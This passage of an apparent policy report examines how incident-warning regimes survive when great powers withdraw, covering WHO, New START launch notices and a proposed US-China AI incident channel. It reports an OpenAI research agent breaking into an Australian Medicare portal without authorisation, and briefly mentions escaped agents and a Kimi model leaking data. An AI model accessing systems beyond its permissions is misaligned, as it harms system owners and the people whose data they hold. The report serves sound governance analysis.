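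The United States still gets some protection from WHO without paying for it, so leaving does less harm than it might seem, at least at first. Worsnop thinks WHO can't sustain its 2026 performance with so many fewer resources. If she is right, the United States and every other country will eventually lose some of that protection. The good results in the first year after the exit may partly reflect skills and systems that earlier US money paid for. For example, South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, which had benefited from years of American investment, identified the Andes virus within 24 hours of receiving samples.

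The administration denies that it has stopped contributing. The State Department says that funding to fight Ebola continues through "allies and partners", and HHS told Reuters that critics overlook its extensive work in Africa. The Ebola pledges partly support this reply, since the $375 million pledged in two months is more than half of what the country used to pay WHO in a year.

But most of that money goes towards treating and containing epidemics that others have already found. It does not fund the WHO staff in Geneva who answer Focal Points' calls at night, check rumours with reluctant governments and warn other countries. The United States still uses that service, which the remaining members pay for.

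## Why do states leave international organisations, and what happens afterwards?

States usually leave an international organisation after failing to change it from within. About half of them return, and the organisation nearly always survives. This is mildly reassuring for WHO, but most of the evidence comes from exits much smaller than the US one. There are fewer cases from arms control, but they are directly about warnings. When the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals broke down, the two countries stopped sending each other most of the notices it required but kept giving advance warning of missile launches.

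### A century of departures

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski (Oxford) and Felicity Vabulas (Pepperdine) count 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals. In the other 101, the organisation suspended a member, often after a coup or a seriously flawed election. The dataset covers 534 organisations that have a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Organisations do not report membership changes to a common register, so the researchers searched a news database and added evidence from archives and other sources.

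Worldwide, states withdraw from international organisations three or four times a year. An explainer in Good Authority, a political science website, reports that 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organisation, but that they left only 90 of the 534 organisations. Withdrawals did not become more common in the last years of the dataset, although there were more organisations to leave.

Withdrawals seem more common than they are because threats make news. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, but dropped the threat before the waiting period ended, after winning lower costs for the United States. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, only six of which meet the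 dataset's definition of an organisation. Leaving six would still be a record for the United States, which had never left more than two in a year.

### Why they leave

In about two-thirds of withdrawals, the departing state wanted to bring about some change, according to Good Authority. A dissatisfied member usually starts by arguing, voting and using its money. If that fails, it can try to show the other members, by leaving, what the organisation would be like without it.

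Two kinds of state are especially likely to do this. One is a state whose preferences have moved away from the other members', which gives it more to complain about and less chance of winning a vote. The other is a state losing power relative to the rest. It has more leverage now than it expects to have later, so it has a reason to use a drastic tactic soon, while a rising state can wait.

Populism and nationalism do not explain withdrawals well. Populist leaders complain more about international organisations, but they do not withdraw their countries at a higher rate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that organisations with strong powers or tough enforcement do not lose more members. Their paper *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) cites conflicting results from other researchers. A 2021 study by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found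 more withdrawals from organisations with more authority, while a 2024 study by Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship. The dispute matters for AI because planners might be tempted to keep a notification regime weak so that the United States and China will stay in it. The evidence for that approach is thin, and the United States left WHO even though WHO could penalise it only for unpaid dues.

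The US exit from WHO fits part of this account. The United States has become an outlier on global health, as its vote against the UN declaration on pandemics showed. It is harder to judge whether relative decline contributed. A country worried about a rising rival might complain, as Trump did, that China paid far less than the United States, but the United States was still WHO's largest funder and had plenty of leverage.

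The bargaining explanation fits less well. Trump's January 2025 order listed complaints but no terms on which the United States would stay. The government stopped paying and recalled its staff at the start of the notice year, when a negotiator would have gained most by holding these steps back as threats. It later proposed its own disease surveillance system. This suggests that the administration wanted to leave more than it wanted a better deal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas allow for such cases, noting that withdrawal can appeal to some voters.

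### Who comes back

About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later rejoin it. The 2024 paper, which uses data covering fewer years, puts the share at 40 percent. The United States had rejoined six of the 12 organisations it left between 1919 and 2011. It rejoined the International Labour Organization within five years of announcing its exit, but stayed out of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea for half a century.

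The US record with UNESCO shows how much a return can depend on American politics. The Reagan administration announced in 1983 that it would leave, objecting to the agency's growing budget among other things. The US rejoined in 2003 under George W. Bush, who said that UNESCO had reformed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that he also wanted international support for the Iraq war. The first Trump administration left in 2018, citing bias against Israel. The US rejoined under Biden in 2023, partly because he did not want China to shape global standards in America's absence. In 2025 the second Trump administration announced another exit, due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

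UNESCO reformed before the United States first returned, but the last three US decisions to leave or rejoin all followed a change of president. If WHO follows the same pattern, the United States could rejoin after the next election and leave again after a later one. An organisation can survive that, but it cannot easily plan its budget around it, and experienced American staff may not come back each time.

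The Soviet bloc's return to WHO in the 1950s fits the finding on returns. The bloc had left as part of a cluster of withdrawals between 1949 and 1952, when eastern European governments quit several global organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that they know of no organisation that has refused to let a member withdraw. WHO came close to refusing the Soviet bloc, but it could not make the absent states attend.

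Leaving can also make later agreements harder to reach. The political scientist Averell Schmidt, whose research the 2024 paper summarises, found that states that withdraw from treaties gain a reputation for inconsistency, and that the other parties ratify fewer treaties with them in the near future. Such a reputation could make other countries warier of a US offer on AI notification, although those with most to gain from American warnings might overlook it.

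### Do other members follow?

Most withdrawals do not lead other states to leave. The risk is higher when the departing state is economically or politically powerful, as when the United States left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. The United States, which provided a quarter of UNIDO's budget, announced its exit in 1995. UNIDO cut staff and restructured. The United Kingdom and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, but UNIDO's head could not persuade the United States to return.

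The United Kingdom left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more countries, including France, had followed by 2017. They may have been copying the United Kingdom, or they may all have been unhappy with UNIDO for the same reasons. In the 1980s, several members left the International Whaling Commission around the same time without needing another country's example, because they disliked its ban on commercial whaling.

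UNIDO is probably the closest parallel to WHO in this research, since both lost a very large funder. Besides the US, only Argentina has left WHO so far, but that is little reassurance after one year, because UNIDO's remaining large funders stayed for well over a decade before several of them left.

### Does the organisation survive?

In their 2024 paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether withdrawals cause organisations to die. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, dissolved its secretariat, or held no full meeting for ten years, but not if it merged or was replaced. Of 532 organisations, 136 died between 1909 and 2014. The researchers then used a survival model, a statistical method that estimates what makes an event such as death come sooner, and allowed for differences in size, region and purpose.

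The departure of a founding member raised an organisation's risk of death, but ordinary withdrawals and the number of states leaving at once made no clear difference. In the year after a founder announces its exit, the risk is estimated at about five times the usual level, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 times to nearly 20. Since about 0.7 percent of organisations died in a typical year, even a fivefold increase would leave the risk below 4 percent. It would presumably be lower still for WHO, because large organisations die less often.

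Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 by not signing its new treaty. The council could not stop tin prices from collapsing in 1985, and it dissolved in 1990. New technology and oversupply would probably have ruined it even if both countries had stayed.

The paper's most surprising result is that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The paper suggests that the shock may prompt reform, or that the remaining members may cooperate better without a difficult partner. But the estimated effect is so large that it implies almost no risk of death. Models of this kind produce such estimates when the event never occurs in the group, so the result probably means only that no organisation in the sample died within a year of such an announcement. Five of the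 51 organisations that lost a powerful member eventually died.

Their 2026 brief applies this idea to WHO and suggests that the US departure may have helped the remaining members agree on the pandemic agreement. That is possible, but the agreement's unfinished annex shows that losing one outlier did not settle the dispute between richer and poorer countries.

### Why the average says little about WHO

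The United States is both a founder of WHO and an economic power, so the two main findings on whether organisations survive a withdrawal point in opposite directions. Neither finding is based on many cases like this one. Seychelles, which left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 and later rejoined, is more typical of the dataset. It left because it could not justify contributing $550,000 a year, an amount the other members could easily do without.

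Looking only at powerful states does not solve the problem, because the category includes any state that ranks among the three largest economies in an organisation. Australia therefore counts as a powerful member of an association of bauxite producers. That association ended after Australia, which mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced its exit in 1991. The effect of an exit depends greatly on what the departing member supplied and whether anyone else could supply it, and an average across all such exits hides this.

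Survival is also a low standard for an alert system. WHO could lose a quarter of its staff, respond more slowly and miss rumours of an outbreak, and still count as fully alive in this research. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that more gradual measures of an organisation's vitality need further study.

### What happened to the notices under New START?

The dataset leaves out treaties that have no permanent organisation, such as New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. New START is still useful here because it required the two countries to exchange detailed data on their forces twice a year and to notify each other when they moved a missile or changed its status. They could also inspect each other's bases.

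Putin announced on 21 February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia argued, among other things, that inspections could help Ukraine attack Russian military sites, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. On 28 February, Russia formally notified the United States and stopped sending all the data and notices the treaty required, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

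The United States considered Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid but responded in kind, withholding its own data update in March and most of its notices from 1 June, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again, but Russia did not.

Without the notices, the State Department could not tell whether Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, although it was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. It reported that satellites and other national means of surveillance could not fully replace what the treaty had provided.

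Both governments said throughout that they would respect the limits themselves. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing them for a year after the treaty ended. The United States never formally replied, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia was still observing the limits and would continue as long as the United States did. In this case the promise to limit weapons lasted longer than the duty to report on them.

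### The launch notices that continued

An older and much narrower agreement fared differently. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. This warning reduces the danger that one side will mistake a test for an attack and fire back.

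New START also required launch notices, so the suspension put them in doubt. In March 2023 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, would not say whether the 1988 agreement covered every test that Russia had to announce under New START (ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal*, 2023). But Russia said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. The United States did the same and also continued to announce major nuclear exercises under a 1989 agreement.

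The launch notices continued after that. In November 2025 the United States told Russia in advance about a Minuteman III missile test, according to CGTN's *U.S. conducts intercontinental missile test, notifies Russia in advance* (2025). In August 2026, six months after New START expired, Russia's foreign ministry said it still sent such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis (RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). This evidence comes mainly from the two governments, but each would quickly notice if the other had stopped sending notices and would have little reason to hide that.

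The narrow duty therefore outlasted the wider treaty, partly because suspending New START did not legally suspend the 1988 agreement. But Russia could have abandoned that agreement too, so its separate status only made the duty easier to keep.

Self-interest probably mattered more. A country that announces a test launch protects itself, because the other side is less likely to mistake the test for an attack and respond. The notice also reveals little, since the other side's satellites would probably detect the launch anyway. Most New START notices, by contrast, existed to help each side check whether the other was complying, which the State Department described as their fundamental purpose. Russia had much less reason to help the United States inspect Russian nuclear forces while the United States was arming Ukraine.

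The two countries also made more ambitious plans for a Joint Data Exchange Center and a wider system of notices before and after launches, but disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust stopped both, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mitigating Miscalculation*.

### A missile test without an agreement

On 6 July 2026, with no such agreement in place, a Chinese submarine fired a nuclear-capable missile into the Pacific. A US State Department official complained that China had not warned every country that might be affected, and that the rest had received "only two hours' notice at best". China's representative in Geneva replied that China had notified the United States and others in advance and had acted responsibly (*US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*, 2026). Both governments accepted that China had sent a warning, but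 without an agreed minimum standard they could disagree about whether it was adequate.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, including the type of missile, the launch area and the expected time, in a statement published by Latvia's Foreign Ministry among others. A broader voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles, the Hague Code of Conduct, already existed and has 145 participating countries. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* points out that the code sets no clear deadline for notices and does not firmly define which missiles they should cover.

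Russia dismissed the US appeal to report missile launches as unrealistic and muddled, according to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026). Moscow said the appeal was not meant for Russia, which already belonged to the Hague Code and exchanged notices with individual countries. Russia was thus willing to keep notifying the United States of launches while rejecting a public US campaign for the same practice.

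### When do alerts survive a break?

The cases suggest some conditions under which an alert arrangement can survive a great power leaving the wider institution around it. This is an inference from three arrangements that differ in many ways.

| Arrangement | Legal basis after the break | Main use of the notices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak alerts under the IHR | Intact, because the United States left WHO but not the 2005 Regulations | Warning others of a disease that could reach them | Continued |
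| Notices under New START | Suspended by Russia, then expired | Checking compliance with limits on weapons | Stopped in 2023 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Intact | Preventing a test from looking like an attack | Continued |

Alerts seem more likely to survive if the duty to send them has its own legal basis, so that a government can leave the larger institution without also having to decide whether to keep sending them. They also need to be useful to both sides while relations are bad. Notices that mainly help a rival check on the sender are likely to stop when the two sides no longer trust each other.

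Someone must also run the channel. The launch notices need little more than an office in each capital, but outbreak alerts depend on WHO's staff, and it is too soon after the US withdrawal to know whether other countries will keep paying for that staff.

No great power gave up the reporting duty itself in either of the surviving arrangements. Russia gave up that duty under New START, and the United States stopped sending most of its own notices about three months later. An arrangement with many members might be more durable, because the others would still have reasons to warn one another, but these cases do not test that.

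The launch notices are also easier to give than AI incident reports would be, because governments plan their missile tests and the other side can usually see whether a launch took place. A government reporting an escaped AI agent would be admitting a failure it might have been able to hide. In that respect AI incidents are closer to outbreaks, such as the one China was slow to report in January 2020.

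## How much would an AI notification regime lose without the United States or China?

An AI notification regime would probably lose far more than outbreak reporting would if the United States or China stayed out. A dangerous virus can appear in almost any country, but the most capable AI models come mostly from American and Chinese companies. The company that built a model is also usually the first to learn that it has done something dangerous. If the country where most incidents start did not take part, other governments might hear of fewer than half of all incidents, even if every other country did.

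### Who knows about an AI incident first?

Emberson estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. Finke (2026) uses this estimate in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* to consider what kind of treaty on AI development the two countries might accept.

If American models stay ahead of Chinese ones, new kinds of incident will usually happen in the United States first. Reports from American companies would then give other countries, including China, several months to prepare before less advanced models could do the same thing. The regime would therefore lose fewer first warnings without China than without the United States. But less advanced models can also break into badly protected networks, so Chinese models could still cause many incidents. A country's share of incidents also depends on how many people use its models,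 what tools the models can operate and how carefully developers contain them during testing.

Within each country, companies hold most of the information. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concluded that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do and how they behave. The department also warned that even developers do not know the full extent of the risks.

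Outbreaks leave evidence in more places than AI incidents do. Patients turn up at clinics, travellers carry the virus abroad, and laboratories in several countries can sequence it. The best evidence of what an AI agent did is in logs on its developer's computers, which outsiders cannot normally read.

Many governments have no dependable way to obtain that evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available by the end of August. The conference is an international body based in Beijing. Contributors to the report included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and a University of Cambridge researcher was among the report's leaders. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear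 gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. A government without such reporting arrangements could join a notification regime and have little to pass on.

One remedy is to put the first duty to notify on companies. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that US law require developers of the most advanced models to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

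Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use. It would not have covered two instructive episodes of 2026, a break-in at an Australian government website and the discovery of weaknesses in widely used encryption, because both involved models that companies were still testing or using internally.

### A calculation with hypothetical numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on where incidents start. Let "coverage" mean the share of all AI incidents that other governments learn about. To find it, multiply each country's share of incidents by the chance that others learn of an incident there, and add up the results:

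coverage = sum over all countries of (share of incidents × chance that others learn of them)

Each incident is counted under the country of the company that built the model, because the information usually starts there. Suppose other governments learn of 80 percent of the incidents in member states but only 20 percent of those in countries outside the regime, where they must rely on victims, journalists and spies. If a country with 60 percent of all incidents is absent, the members' incidents contribute 32 points to coverage (40 × 0.8) and the absent country's contribute 12 (60 × 0.2). Coverage, the share of all incidents that other governments learn of, is then 44 percent.

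| Who is outside the regime | Their share of incidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 80% |
| A small country | 5% | 77% |
| The second-largest source of incidents | 25% | 65% |
| The largest source | 60% | 44% |
| The two largest sources | 85% | 29% |
| The largest source, but its companies report directly to other governments | 60% | 68% |

In the last case, the absent country's companies tell others about 60 percent of its incidents. Outbreak reporting is closer to the small-country case, since no single state is the source of most dangerous outbreaks.

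These results depend mainly on the absent country's share of incidents and on how much more likely other governments are to learn of a member's incident than an outsider's. If that difference is 60 percentage points, each additional 10 percent of incidents that starts outside the regime lowers coverage by 6 points. If other governments could discover half of an outsider's incidents instead of a fifth, coverage would be 62 percent without the country where the most incidents start.

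The estimate that others would learn of 80 percent of members' incidents is probably too high, given how few countries have stable reporting arrangements. If they learned of only half, coverage would start at 50 percent and fall to 32 percent without the largest source. The loss would be 18 points instead of 36, but only because coverage would be lower to begin with.

The formula gives a minor mishap the same weight as a disaster. If the worst incidents involve the most capable models, losing the United States would do more damage than its share of incidents suggests. The formula also treats a warning that arrives after three months the same as one that arrives within a day, although the difference can be large.

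### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieced together the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

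The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the data was aggregated statistics and the agent had not accessed any individual's medical records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He and other ministers were angrier about the delay. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office.

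| Period | Length | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not found the breach. |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia. |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news had not reached the prime minister's office. |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It began the review after a July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish investigating before giving Australian agencies a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

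A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have removed almost all of the 29 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Similarly, no reporting duty could have revealed the hantavirus on the MV Hondius before anyone tested for it. During both periods, someone more dangerous could have exploited the flaw in the portal, and for at least four weeks OpenAI could have warned the people able to fix it.

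Australia was responsible for the last nine days of delay, though OpenAI contributed by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI had sent useful information, explaining that the agent could run commands on the server without a password, and had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Technical staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it four days later.

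A permanent contact point, like the Focal Points under the IHR, would probably have shortened this stage. But PM&C also found that officials were slow to consider the incident's wider implications, because the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and officials were unsure whether this incident was something new.

OpenAI seems to have had no specific legal duty to tell Australia. The review called the timing and method of its disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The review also advised the government to keep encouraging leading AI companies to do research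 and training in Australia, to gain more leverage over them. This suggests that a national reporting law may have limited force against a company that operates mainly abroad.

The breach does show that a company can warn another country without going through its own government, since OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency. In the calculation, direct reports like this raise coverage from 44 to 68 percent. But one disclosure cannot show how often companies disclose. Australia knows about this breach because OpenAI searched its records and decided to write, and nobody outside a company can count the incidents it never finds or never mentions. After the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed comparable incidents in other countries, and more are expected, according to the Australian review.

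### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses?

While testing unreleased models, researchers at the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026).

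The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA nevertheless urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. This encryption is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses.

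Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred journalists to the NSA when asked who had made it.

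The companies say only that they made their discoveries "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long Britain waited. They mention no legal duty to report, and the United States is the only government they say they told. Britain could rely on a close intelligence relationship with the United States, but most countries, including China, have nothing comparable.

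There was good reason for the secrecy, because details of a weakness in encryption that many countries use would help each recipient defend itself but also help it read other people's messages. Technical details of the Medicare breach, by contrast, mainly helped Australia repair its own website. The US agencies therefore urged a change of encryption without revealing what the companies had found. An AI notification regime would sometimes have to do the same, telling governments what to fix while withholding the methods. Some governments would then have to act on a warning they could not check from a country they might not trust.

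The British case also complicates the coverage calculation, because some governments would learn more than others about an absent country's incidents. If the country with the most incidents stayed out, a close ally might still learn of half its incidents and a rival of none. The ally's coverage would be 62 percent and the rival's 32 percent. America's allies might therefore feel less need than other countries to bring the United States into a regime.

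### Could other countries find out on their own?

Other countries would detect some incidents even if the country where they began didn't report them. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the staff would know at once, whether or not the agent's home country belonged to the regime. The 20 percent assumed for outsiders may therefore be too low for the most harmful incidents. In the Medicare breach, the agency apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it, but this is only weak evidence against a higher figure because the agent had not disrupted anything.

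But noticing an attack is easier than understanding it. The hospital might not know that the intruder was an AI agent, which company built it or how many copies were running elsewhere. The developer could answer those questions fastest and might also be able to switch the agent off.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow incidents to originate in more countries. A criminal group or a careless company can run one in a country with no major AI developers, and the original developer may never find out. If such models reduced the largest country's share of incidents from 60 to 40 percent, coverage without that country would be 56 percent instead of 44.

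That would make a regime less dependent on the United States and China, but probably harder to run. The developer of a downloaded model does not have the logs, so reports would have to come from the model's users or from the victims. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source AI. New dangers would still tend to appear first at the companies with the most capable unreleased models, as the weaknesses in encryption did.

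Some information would also emerge as other developers caught up. If China took part without the United States, other countries might learn of many new dangers when Chinese models reached the same level, about seven months later by the estimate Finke uses. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But a later discovery is a poor substitute for an early warning, and a rival that found the same weaknesses might exploit them quietly.

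Membership would not guarantee reports, as China's conduct early in the COVID-19 pandemic showed. If the largest source of AI incidents joined a regime but other countries still learned of only 20 percent of its incidents, coverage would be 44 percent, the same as if it had stayed out. Other governments would learn more from a country that refused to join but let its companies report to them directly than from a member that withheld reports.

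## Which AI notification arrangements have the United States and China accepted?

The United States and China have accepted one arrangement for official warnings about AI incidents, a channel between their two governments. They agreed on it in September 2026, and by the end of November there was no public sign that anyone was operating it. Neither government signed the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration whose signatories promise to share alerts among a wider group, although OpenAI and Anthropic did.

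The US record only partly fits the apparent pattern of refusing multilateral duties and accepting only bilateral or voluntary arrangements. The country has left voluntary groups and stayed in some binding treaties.

### What the United States has turned down

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The declaration was not binding and did not require anyone to report incidents, so the US refusal is weak evidence of how the United States would treat a duty to send alerts.

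That September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He held the same position a year later, just after the agreement with China. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

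In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact* summarises an analysis by Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, who found that the country still supported most of the major technology bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The main digital groups it left were the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber security.

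Those two groups have little power over their members. The ITU's Radio Regulations, by contrast, are a binding treaty. Under it, governments notify the ITU of the frequencies they use so that others can avoid interfering with them. The United States has many satellites to protect, so it has good reason to keep sending those notices.

### How the US-China channel came about

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. The United States left its chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That presumably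 made agreement easier, because the two governments did not have to settle their hardest technology dispute first.

China was slower to confirm an agreement. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked its foreign ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline, as Bessent had said. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to an earlier statement and to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Xi Jinping was at the White House the same day and urged safeguards for AI, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments announced the channel within two days.

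Bessent later said that his talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) also reports Bessent's view that China had underestimated its own open-source models. Bessent cited a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he is right, China has its own reason to want warnings, since an American company may sometimes be the first to notice that a Chinese model has gone wrong.

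### What the two governments promised

The article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements from both governments. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same sentences but wrote "AI" throughout.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, although researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use his term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text suggests otherwise. The two governments are presumably referring to the same channel, but they have published no shared definition of what it covers.

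More importantly, the two governments promised a channel for communication, whereas Bessent had originally proposed a mechanism for notification. A government could keep that promise by staffing the channel, without ever reporting an incident through it. Bessent has since described the channel as a direct way for either side to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. That description is closer to a duty to notify, but it is one side's account.

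The IHR settle most of the practical questions that the two announcements leave open.

| | Outbreaks, under the IHR | AI incidents, under the US-China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes | None in the announcements |
| What to report | Four listed diseases, and events that meet two of four criteria | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no definition |
| Who reports | A Focal Point in each country | Not announced |
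| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | Not announced |
| After the first alert | The state sends further details, and WHO can offer help | Not announced |
| Warning other countries | WHO informs the other parties | Not announced |

The missing definition could cause trouble because the two governments worry about different things. In September, China's spy chief warned that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare that threatens the country's political stability, as Brown reported. China might therefore want a warning when a foreign model floods its internet with political messages. The United States would probably treat those messages as speech and expect warnings about escaped agents and attacks on networks.

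A warning is also useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. The US government could use the channel to say that the break-in was an accident and explain how to stop the agent, but Chinese officials might suspect that the attack was deliberate and the explanation an excuse. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so a technical event could look like an attack.

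A channel also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two defence ministers. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), the September summit also produced a promise to improve on this record, with a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

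### Was the channel working after the November talks?

US officials kept describing the channel as a plan. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, Brown reported that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. On 10 November, Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two countries planned to establish a channel for rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Most likely, the leaders agreed on the idea in September and left the procedure for later.

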